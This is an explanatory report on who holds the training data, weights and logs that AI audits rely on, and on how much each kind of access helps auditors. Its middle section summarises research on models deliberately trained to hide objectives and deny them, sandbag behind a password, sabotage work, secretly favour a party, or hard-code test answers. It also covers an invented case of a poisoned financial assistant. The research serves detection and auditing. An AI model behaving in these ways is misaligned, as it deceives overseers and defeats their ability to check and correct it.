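# Who holds the training data, weights and logs that AI audits depend on

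## The records an AI audit needs and who holds them

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, and often of the company behind it, by someone qualified to judge whether claims about the system are true or whether it meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists an organisation's records among the things an auditor examines, along with its activities, technology and claims. An auditor can check some claims by using the system. If a company says that its chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock, anyone with an account can test this by asking it. Other claims are about the past, such as what data the model was trained on, which version answered on a given day, or what instructions it had at the time. To check these, the auditor needs records that somebody else usually holds.

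Any of five parties may hold the records an audit needs. The developer trains the model (EU law calls this company the provider). Data suppliers sell, collect or label the training material. A cloud company runs the model on its own computers and rents it out. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, and the user is the person who types the question. One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models and also offers them to the public at claude.ai.

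### One answer, from training to reply

Suppose an insurance company puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on Claude, which the insurer rents through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers. A customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, and the chatbot tells her it does.

The oldest record behind that answer is the corpus, the text, images or other data on which the developer trained the model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the corpus for Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Some of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026. The rest includes licensed datasets, private datasets from unnamed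 third parties, chats from users who allowed it, text generated by other AI models, and physical texts the company acquired. Developers usually volunteer less than this. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) covers the training data of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in three sentences.

Anthropic holds the assembled corpus, but others may hold pieces of it. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue for criminal investigators of the traces that AI systems leave, notes that any party that helped acquire raw data may have it. Anthropic's account of the Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources. Such firms can also hold records of the fine-tuning work. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, a spreadsheet of websites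 that gig workers were to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude sat in an open Google Drive folder until journalists pointed it out. The labelling firm Surge AI reportedly created the spreadsheet.

Training turns the corpus into weights, the numbers that, together with the code that runs them, make up the model. A long training run can fail or need several attempts, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. More training then changes the weights again. As Anthropic describes it, human reviewers in this stage judge several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. By the release date, a developer may have many checkpoints, of which customers will use one or two. The developer then delivers the model to AWS, which runs it.

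Before the customer's question reaches the model, the insurer's software adds standing instructions (the system prompt) and a few passages looked up in the company's policy documents. Those documents and their search index are the retrieval data. They are stored outside the model, usually by the insurer or a firm acting for it, and they change whenever someone rewrites a policy. The model receives the instructions, passages and question together, and engineers call this combined input the context window. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that it usually disappears with the request unless someone has arranged to save it.

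An inference log records the exchange itself, including the input, the output, the time, the model version and sometimes the reasoning and the calls to other software. Who has one depends on which model the insurer rents and how it has set up its account. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from the Claude Fable 5 models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, and Anthropic does not receive them. AWS keeps no prompts or outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. An arrangement in which the supplier stores neither after processing is called zero data retention, and it generally has exceptions. The insurer can keep its own log in its AWS account, but logging is off by default, as AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains. If an insurer rents Opus 4.8 and leaves logging off, the only copy of the burst-pipe answer may be in its website's database or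 on the customer's phone.

If the chatbot can also act, say by opening a claim and booking a plumber, it is an agent. The full record of one run, with the agent's reasoning, actions and results, is called a transcript. The deployer normally holds it, because the deployer's software runs the agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe such recording as increasingly common but not guaranteed. Even a careful deployer's record may be incomplete, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor the context that users supply.

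Audits also need ordinary paperwork, such as test results, release decisions, company policies and hosting contracts, which can matter more than the specialized records. Staeves and colleagues examined the public file of the US investigation into the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and found 30 records that concerned the AI system. Four came from the system in use, including sensor readings and the car's classifications of what it saw. Nearly all the others were policies, procedures, audits and technical descriptions. None was a training set or a copy of a model. This was only one crash, and other inquiries may need different records. A copyright inquiry, for example, would start with the training data. Still, Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with the paperwork because reading it requires no new techniques.

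### Custody, ownership and access

Custody of a record is the practical power to keep, copy, change, delete or show it, while ownership is legal title to it. One company can own something that another has custody of. On Bedrock, for example, AWS copies a developer's model software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Anthropic may own its software there, but it could not fulfil a request for the logs in those accounts because it does not have them.

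Auditors can have access to records, meaning permission to read them, without having custody of them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho describe how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a host of AI models and datasets. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report. Someone with this kind of access can read a record but has no power to prevent its later deletion.

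The law that applies also depends on who holds the records. A developer and a cloud company may hold records about the same chatbot in different countries, and an investigator may be able to compel only one of them to hand them over.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor see

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only give a system inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and the activations (the internal signals that the weights produce as the model runs) and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two, and might include the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer built the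 system and how people use it, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

An auditor might test a chatbot for sycophancy, the tendency to pander to its user's opinions. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and find no flattery, but the chatbot might still flatter the user in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor can look inside the model for any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model has nothing to pander to, which is stronger evidence. Neither method would show whether the developer knew about the problem before releasing the model. For that, the auditor needs outside-the-box access to the developer's internal test reports.

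Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data. Brundage and colleagues include it, as do Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who use "grey-box access" to mean access to the logs, prompts and retrieval data of a deployer that cannot see inside the model. In an audit report, "white-box access" may therefore mean access to the weights alone or to both the weights and the training data. Casper and colleagues' narrower definition, which leaves out the training data, is more useful for questions of custody because a company can give an auditor access to its weights while withholding its training data.

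Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how the findings of an investigation depend on the records each party holds. A financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data and reports this with high confidence. The firm has its logs, prompts, retrieval data and agent traces. It can show that the suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its own policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator has only outputs, so it can show a pattern of harm but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs. Because the case is invented, it proves nothing about how often real inquiries go this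 way, but it does show that the party with the best evidence about the cause might also be to blame. More access is not always more useful, either, and Goyal and colleagues found that its value depends heavily on what the auditor is trying to detect.

### Five questions to ask of any record

Getting into the room with a record is only a start. Before relying on it, an auditor has to ask:

1. Does it exist?
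2. Is it complete?
3. Is it unaltered?
4. Does it concern the model that is actually in use?
5. Can the auditor reach it in time?

Logs are the records whose existence is most in doubt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that inference logs are easy enough to recover when they exist, and that the problem is often that nobody created them.

Complete records matter most when a developer claims that it did not do something. Finding one page of a novel in the training corpus disproves a claim that the developer did not train on it, but confirming the claim requires the entire corpus and some assurance that no other corpus exists. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of establishing that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. They expect even fairly serious audits to fail at this. In their view, an audit lasting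 several months, with samples of the training logs and subsets of the training data, could still miss a training run that the company had not disclosed.

To show that nobody has changed a file, its holder can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and deposit it with someone else. This works well for weights and datasets, which stay fixed. A document store that staff edit every day needs a dated snapshot first. In either case, the hash can only reveal changes made after the holder computed it. If the insurer hashes its policy documents a week after the customer complains, the hash can't show whether anyone changed them during that week.

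An intact record may still describe the wrong model. In the invented case, the regulator saves the assistant's outputs and the version name it was given, then learns that the developer has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the regulator lacked model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between a given behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieval data that produced it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for more basic records: the exact version of the model and of the system around it, the settings that control randomness in its answers, and a log of changes for each new version. Even with all of these, the model may not give the same answer to the same question.

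Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the AI chips comes first, since the next request may overwrite it, followed by context windows, logs and retrieval data, then the weights and finally the training data. The most durable records often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer, out of reach of whoever first suffers the harm. The shorter-lived records may be gone before anyone asks for them. If AWS keeps the burst-pipe exchange for 30 days and the customer's dispute reaches an auditor in the third month, that copy no longer exists.

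A record can pass on all five counts and still not settle the claim, because no one yet knows how to interpret it. Staeves and colleagues matched the questions that investigators are likely to ask with the relevant records, and rated how well current methods can answer them. They rated established techniques as sufficient to find out whether someone swapped the model during deployment. By the same ratings, working out whether a model has memorised a particular text, or which user input led an agent to take a particular action, requires techniques that do not exist yet. The ratings are their own judgement, and they expect the ratings to change as methods improve.

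Companies make, or dispute, claims like the five below, and each one sends the auditor to a different set of holders.

| Claim | Records that would test it | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|
| "The model was not trained on these books." | The whole corpus, including earlier versions and discarded parts; records of purchases, downloads and crawling; the software that filtered the data | Developer; data suppliers for their own share |
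| "The released model is the one that was tested." | The tested checkpoint or its hash; the test reports; the weights now in service; the deployment records and change log | Developer; cloud company for the copy it runs |
| "The agent was told not to do this." | The system prompt and user instructions in force at the time; the context window; the transcript | Deployer; user for their own instructions; sometimes the developer or cloud company |
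| "The chatbot never told the customer that she was covered." | The inference log, with time and model version; the chat history on the website and on the customer's device | Deployer and user; cloud company or developer for a limited period, if at all |
| "The answer rested on the policy wording in force that day." | A dated snapshot of the retrieval data; a log of the passages that the system looked up | Deployer, or the firm that stores its documents |

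## What auditors find with and without the weights and data

To measure how much access helps auditors, researchers hide a flaw in a model, give auditors different kinds of access and see who finds the flaw. They call this an auditing game. The organisers know what they planted, so they can mark the auditors' answers, which nobody can do for an audit of a real product.

### A model with a hidden objective

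Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They set out to train a model to seek high scores from a reward model, even at the expense of useful answers, and to conceal that objective. A reward model is a second model that often scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, so a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well but are less useful.

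They invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and generated documents that presented them as facts about reward models. They trained the model on these documents, then on sample answers that exploited some of the biases. They then trained it to deny the objective when asked. The finished model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as particular habits. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers can't detect these exploits from the outputs alone, because the biases are fictional. Someone who gets a curry recipe with chocolate in it will probably think it is a bad recipe.

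Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. The three that had the weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in ways meant to trip it up, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features a person can label. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team, which could only query the model through a programming interface, did not find it.

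The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the score which made the difference. The data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that spelled out the biases. If a real model picked up a bad objective by accident, its developer might have no such documents. There was only one model and one team with restricted access, so luck and skill could account for some of the result.

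Later work on the same game gives a better idea of what each record contributed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can replay the game without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hunch. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which read the model's activations, and a search of the training data by meaning were both "key to winning". The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

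There is also some evidence of what auditors can find with the weights but not the data. Other researchers rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested a new technique on the copy. The technique adds a small set of weights, trained to make a model describe what it has learned. The adapted model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, but not the objective that would have explained them to an auditor.

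### When looking inside the model did not help

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, and the results were less favourable to white-box access. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

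With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a helper model to write many varied text fragments for the audited model to continue. The next two best tools were also black-box. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

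Part of the trouble was that the agent made poor use of what it saw. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up on the clue, so the scores reflect this agent's skill as well as the value of the access.

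Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods worked better. The models they tested had learned secrets, such as the user's gender, and denied knowing them. Reading the activations helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but the most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that agents with activation-reading tools predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that only read the transcript.

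Some of these "black-box" methods require more access than an ordinary account on a chatbot's website provides. They involve writing the start of the model's reply, or making it continue raw text outside the chat format. A company could refuse to allow either and still tell the public that auditors had black-box access.

More access can also make an audit look better than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared reports written with and without evidence from inside the model. This evidence raised the average number of citations per report from 3.87 to 10.13, but the average was still 9.65 when the researchers shuffled the evidence to check its relevance.

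### Hidden ability and open sabotage

If a developer says its model is too weak at some dangerous task to be a threat, the auditor has to consider sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

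The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. Activation-based detectors identified the other sandbagging model but also produced false alarms, some triggered by the planted habits.

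The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model can be doesn't have to determine whether it was sandbagging, but does need the weights or a developer willing to run the training.

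Auditors may need only a model's outputs if the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher given two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly.

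The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts were usually right, but the averages and overall summary obscured the evidence. The researcher found the other two models by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An auditor who received only the summary would probably have passed two models whose output included stated plans to do damage.

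### How far queries can replace access

The games compare a few fixed kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues instead asked how much of one resource it takes to make up for a lack of another. They varied three resources together: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had.

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor and trained it to do one audit task. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's outputs. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in those outputs, and later levels added its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They varied the number of adjustable values in the probe to represent different amounts of computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained a probe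 for every combination of access level and probe size, repeating each 64 times to allow for chance.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries to examine small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) that Goyal and colleagues had trained for the purpose. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs.

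For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector scores each reply for how likely it is to be a lie, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC does not measure how many honest replies the detector would flag in practice, which depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

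In the substitution task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Confidence scores added 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers added roughly another 0.11. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the prediction. The simulated developer handed over the genuine internal activity for the substituted input, but a real one might fake that too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than faking an answer, but they didn't test it.

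The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some system prompts told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and the probe had to pick out the lies without seeing those prompts. These are the average AUROCs for the four models with the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
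| Text of the query and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A hundred transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers (0.90). The best results needed both many transcripts and a hidden layer, but layers beyond the first added little. The 0.90 also depends on word probabilities, which would count as grey-box access. An auditor with only the text of 3,000 transcripts gets 0.86.

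How well extra transcripts make up for the lack of a hidden layer varies by model. On Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one. On Qwen's, the 3,000 transcripts gave 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the 100 with a hidden layer. A regulator that set an access rule after testing one model could therefore get it wrong for the next.

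All these scores come from testing probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. On new kinds, the average score for probes with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on this test. Those two probes did slightly worse with access to the hidden layers than with word probabilities alone, and extra transcripts also tended to lower the scores of probes with hidden-layer access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned signs specific to the training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. Real auditors don't have thousands of labelled examples of the lie they are looking for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well probes would work in an audit.

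Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or logs, but they name both as possible extensions, along with internal documents and the weights. They use "data" to mean queries and responses, so they measured the tradeoff between queries and a view of the model's internal activity. Their results do not show whether an auditor can do without the training data.

### What changes when the auditor can read the training data

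Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, varied access to training data, though on a small scale. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which a customer can use to remove the model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent different combinations of tools and had it judge 13 fine-tuned models, eight of them harmful.

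An agent that could only question the models before and after fine-tuning got an AUROC of 0.563, barely above chance, while one that could only view the training examples got 0.849. The examples showed what the customer was trying to teach the model, whereas models that were dangerous under the right prompt often gave harmless answers to ordinary questions.

With both kinds of access, the agent scored 0.788, lower than with the data alone. Having more ways to question the models also let it find small weaknesses in the harmless ones, and it raised their risk scores. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, the agent caught 23.1% of the harmful models from the data alone and 1.4% from questions alone. A full set of tools, which let it turn clues from the data into targeted tests, raised the catch rate to 56.2%. None of these agents looked at the models' weights or activations.

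The developer in this case was auditing its customer and already had the fine-tuning file, which is much smaller than a developer's whole training corpus. An outside auditor of the developer would have to get access to the data and then search far more of it. Even so, this is the clearest measurement of what training data adds, and it suggests that an auditor who has the data but can't see inside the model can do better than one who only asks the model questions.

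### Which claims need deep access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their argument is mostly compatible with the finding that queries can sometimes substitute for fuller access, as long as the claim under audit is specified.

To check a claim about how often something happens in ordinary use, such as a gap in approval rates, auditors usually benefit more from running many queries than from seeing the model's hidden layers. A regulator checking such a claim would be worse off if it gained access to the hidden layers but had to accept a limit of ten queries.

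Queries are much weaker for checking a claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, because the auditor has to find the situation that triggers it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied models that secretly favour one person or organisation, and only in certain circumstances. An auditor can search for this by testing each candidate beneficiary in each candidate circumstance. With 50 beneficiaries, 200 circumstances and 20 conversations per pair, for example, the search takes 200,000 conversations, and the true pair might not be among those tested. White-box methods may do better, but the study did not try them, and *AuditBench* gives reason not to assume that they would.

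The case for deep access is strongest where someone may be deceiving the auditor. With predictions alone, the probe could not detect substituted answers no matter how many queries it made, and the sandbagging investigators had to train the models to recover their full ability. A related problem, checking whether the company is serving the model it claims to serve, has its own tests.

This trade-off doesn't apply to claims about the past, because a new query shows only what the model does now. Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules set access, queries and computing power together for each audit objective. That is sensible for claims about behaviour, but for claims about the past, the rules would also have to name the records. No experiment has yet measured how much logs or internal documents add to what an auditor finds.

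## Training data: who keeps it and how it can be checked

Web archives, publishers, data firms and users may still have copies of the raw material that went into a developer's corpus, and auditors can sometimes get it from them. But auditors can't get the record of what the developer did with that material from these sources.

### From web page to corpus

Most language-model corpora start with web pages. Developers collect some of these with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy what they find. The site's owner has the live page but may later change or delete it, and the crawler's copy may then be the only record of the old version. A site's server logs can show that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, visited a page, but not whether OpenAI trained on it. Outsiders also can't always tell who did the crawling. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the collection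 period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI started in 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages, but OpenAI does not say who.

Developers also take pages from Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download and search. These pages should be the easiest part of a corpus to check, but Common Crawl publishes a new version for each round of collection, and most developers don't disclose which versions they used, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. If it did, a publisher's subscriber-only articles could end up in the corpus of a developer whose own crawler respects paywalls.

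Some datasets link to the data instead of including it. LAION-5B, an image dataset, consists of web addresses and captions, and each developer has to download the pictures. Some pictures disappear or change over time, so two developers who download them a year apart get different sets. An auditor who downloads them later may get a set that doesn't match either developer's.

Other datasets go offline altogether, such as Books3, a collection of books that was taken down after a copyright complaint. A takedown doesn't remove the copies that developers already have, so it mainly hurts outsiders who want to see what was in the dataset. The lab found that developers rarely explain what they do when a public source they used is withdrawn. Deleted book datasets have also become an issue in court.

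Licensed material is easier to trace because the publisher keeps the original and both sides have the contract. For text generated by AI models, there is often no record outside the company. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. Anthropic may also train on data from its employees' use of its unreleased models. An auditor may be able to ask only the developer about such data.

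The developer then filters the material to remove duplicates, poor writing, illegal content and some personal information. A page may therefore be in Common Crawl and never reach the model. To find out whether it did, outsiders would need the filtered corpus, or the filtering software with its exact settings. Repeating the filtering would also be expensive. According to figures IBM gave for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. Data processing accounted for $4 million of that, twice what IBM spent on the final pre-training run.

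The developer then decides how much of each source the model will see, a step called mixing. A developer might show the model an encyclopedia several times but use only a fraction of the web pages it collected. Two companies could therefore start with identical files and train different models. An auditor who has the files but not the proportions can tell what data was available to the model, but not how much weight each source had.

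Developers revise the corpus as they go, and storing old versions earns them nothing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European law allows a provider whose model came out before August 2025 to omit information from its public summary if it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as the provider discloses and justifies the gap. The auditor of an older model may find that nobody can reconstruct its corpus, even if the developer cooperates.

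### What data suppliers hold

Many of the examples and ratings used in fine-tuning come from people working for outside firms. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions data that "our vendors" created and says that experienced professionals helped produce examples of office work, but it doesn't name the vendors. These firms may have records that the developer never receives, such as rejected drafts, the instructions given to each worker and the identities of the people who wrote the answers. An auditor trying to explain a model's strange habit might learn more from those instructions than from the finished examples.

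Mercor is one of these suppliers. It recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, *Fortune*, 2026). The attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

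The Mercor breach gave outsiders some idea of what a supplier stores. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the exposed information about contractors included biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that there were at least seven class actions. Mercor has not confirmed that the stolen material included its customers' training datasets. Screenshots of people at work could help an auditor establish how a dataset was made. They also give a supplier good reason to delete its records early, and a developer that wants to protect its methods may insist that the supplier does so.

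### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission intends as a "common minimal baseline". Its three sections cover the model and the size of its data, the data's sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

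OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little a completed template can tell an auditor:

| Subject | OpenAI's answer | What an auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top band | The actual amount |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | The versions used |
| Main websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | The names of the sites |
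| Private datasets | Third-party data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | The suppliers and the datasets |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" automated filters and classifiers | The filters used and what they removed |

The rules allow some of this vagueness. Developers can leave out private datasets that they did not license from rightsholders, unless those datasets are already publicly known, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But even small companies have to disclose the top 5% of the domain names they crawled or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found no developer that had named specific sites. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not show whether the company had crawled Reddit.

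More developers now publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 and believes that another 46 models should have one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, meaning how far people could act on the information. Claude Opus 5's summary got a C and a D+. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+.

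The grades measure the quality of the document, not how much an auditor can learn from it. Bria AI got a B+ and an A for an image model that it said it had trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. The graders also had no corpus to check the answers against. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book was in the corpus. An author who wants to prove that their book was has to do so in court.

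California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that it requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train any generative AI system released since January 2022, including 12 categories of information. The AI company xAI sued to overturn the law. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI claims trade-secret protection even for material it obtained from others. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that in March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker points out that this is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

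For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model as of May 2025, before the EU duty applied and when disclosure was mostly voluntary. Companies averaged 31% on questions about how they acquired their data and 15% on questions about the properties of the finished corpus, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight companies scored zero on the corpus questions, including AI21 Labs, even though it scored 92% on the acquisition questions.

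Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, which is plausible because a list of sources could help future plaintiffs. But IBM, which faces the same law, scored 100% in both groups and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. Companies can evidently disclose more than most of them do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may gain more from openness than a company with a popular chatbot.

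### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

An outsider who can't see the training data can look for traces of it in the model. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. It relies on models' tendency to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they weren't trained on.

"Slightly better" has to be measured against something, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. The stronger tests therefore use reference models (also called shadow models), which the tester trains to imitate the one under investigation. Some of them train on the text and some do not. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the tester records how well each reference model predicts the text, then does the same for the target model. If the target's score is *s*, the tester calculates:

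ratio = p(*s* | trained on the text) / p(*s* | not trained on the text)

A ratio of 4 means the score is four times as likely from a model trained on the text as from one that was not. The tester chooses a threshold and counts any text with a ratio above it as part of the corpus.

The membership inference signal weakens as models grow, because developers train them on more data and repeat each text fewer times, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the LiRA attack on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings (0.5 is chance). Attacks that skip the reference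 models need less compute but can do little better than guessing.

These conditions were favourable because the best test for finding out what is in a secret corpus works best for people who already have very similar data. The researchers knew what was in the corpus and could train reference models on the same kind of data. Someone testing a commercial model has neither advantage, and the model is likely to be far larger.

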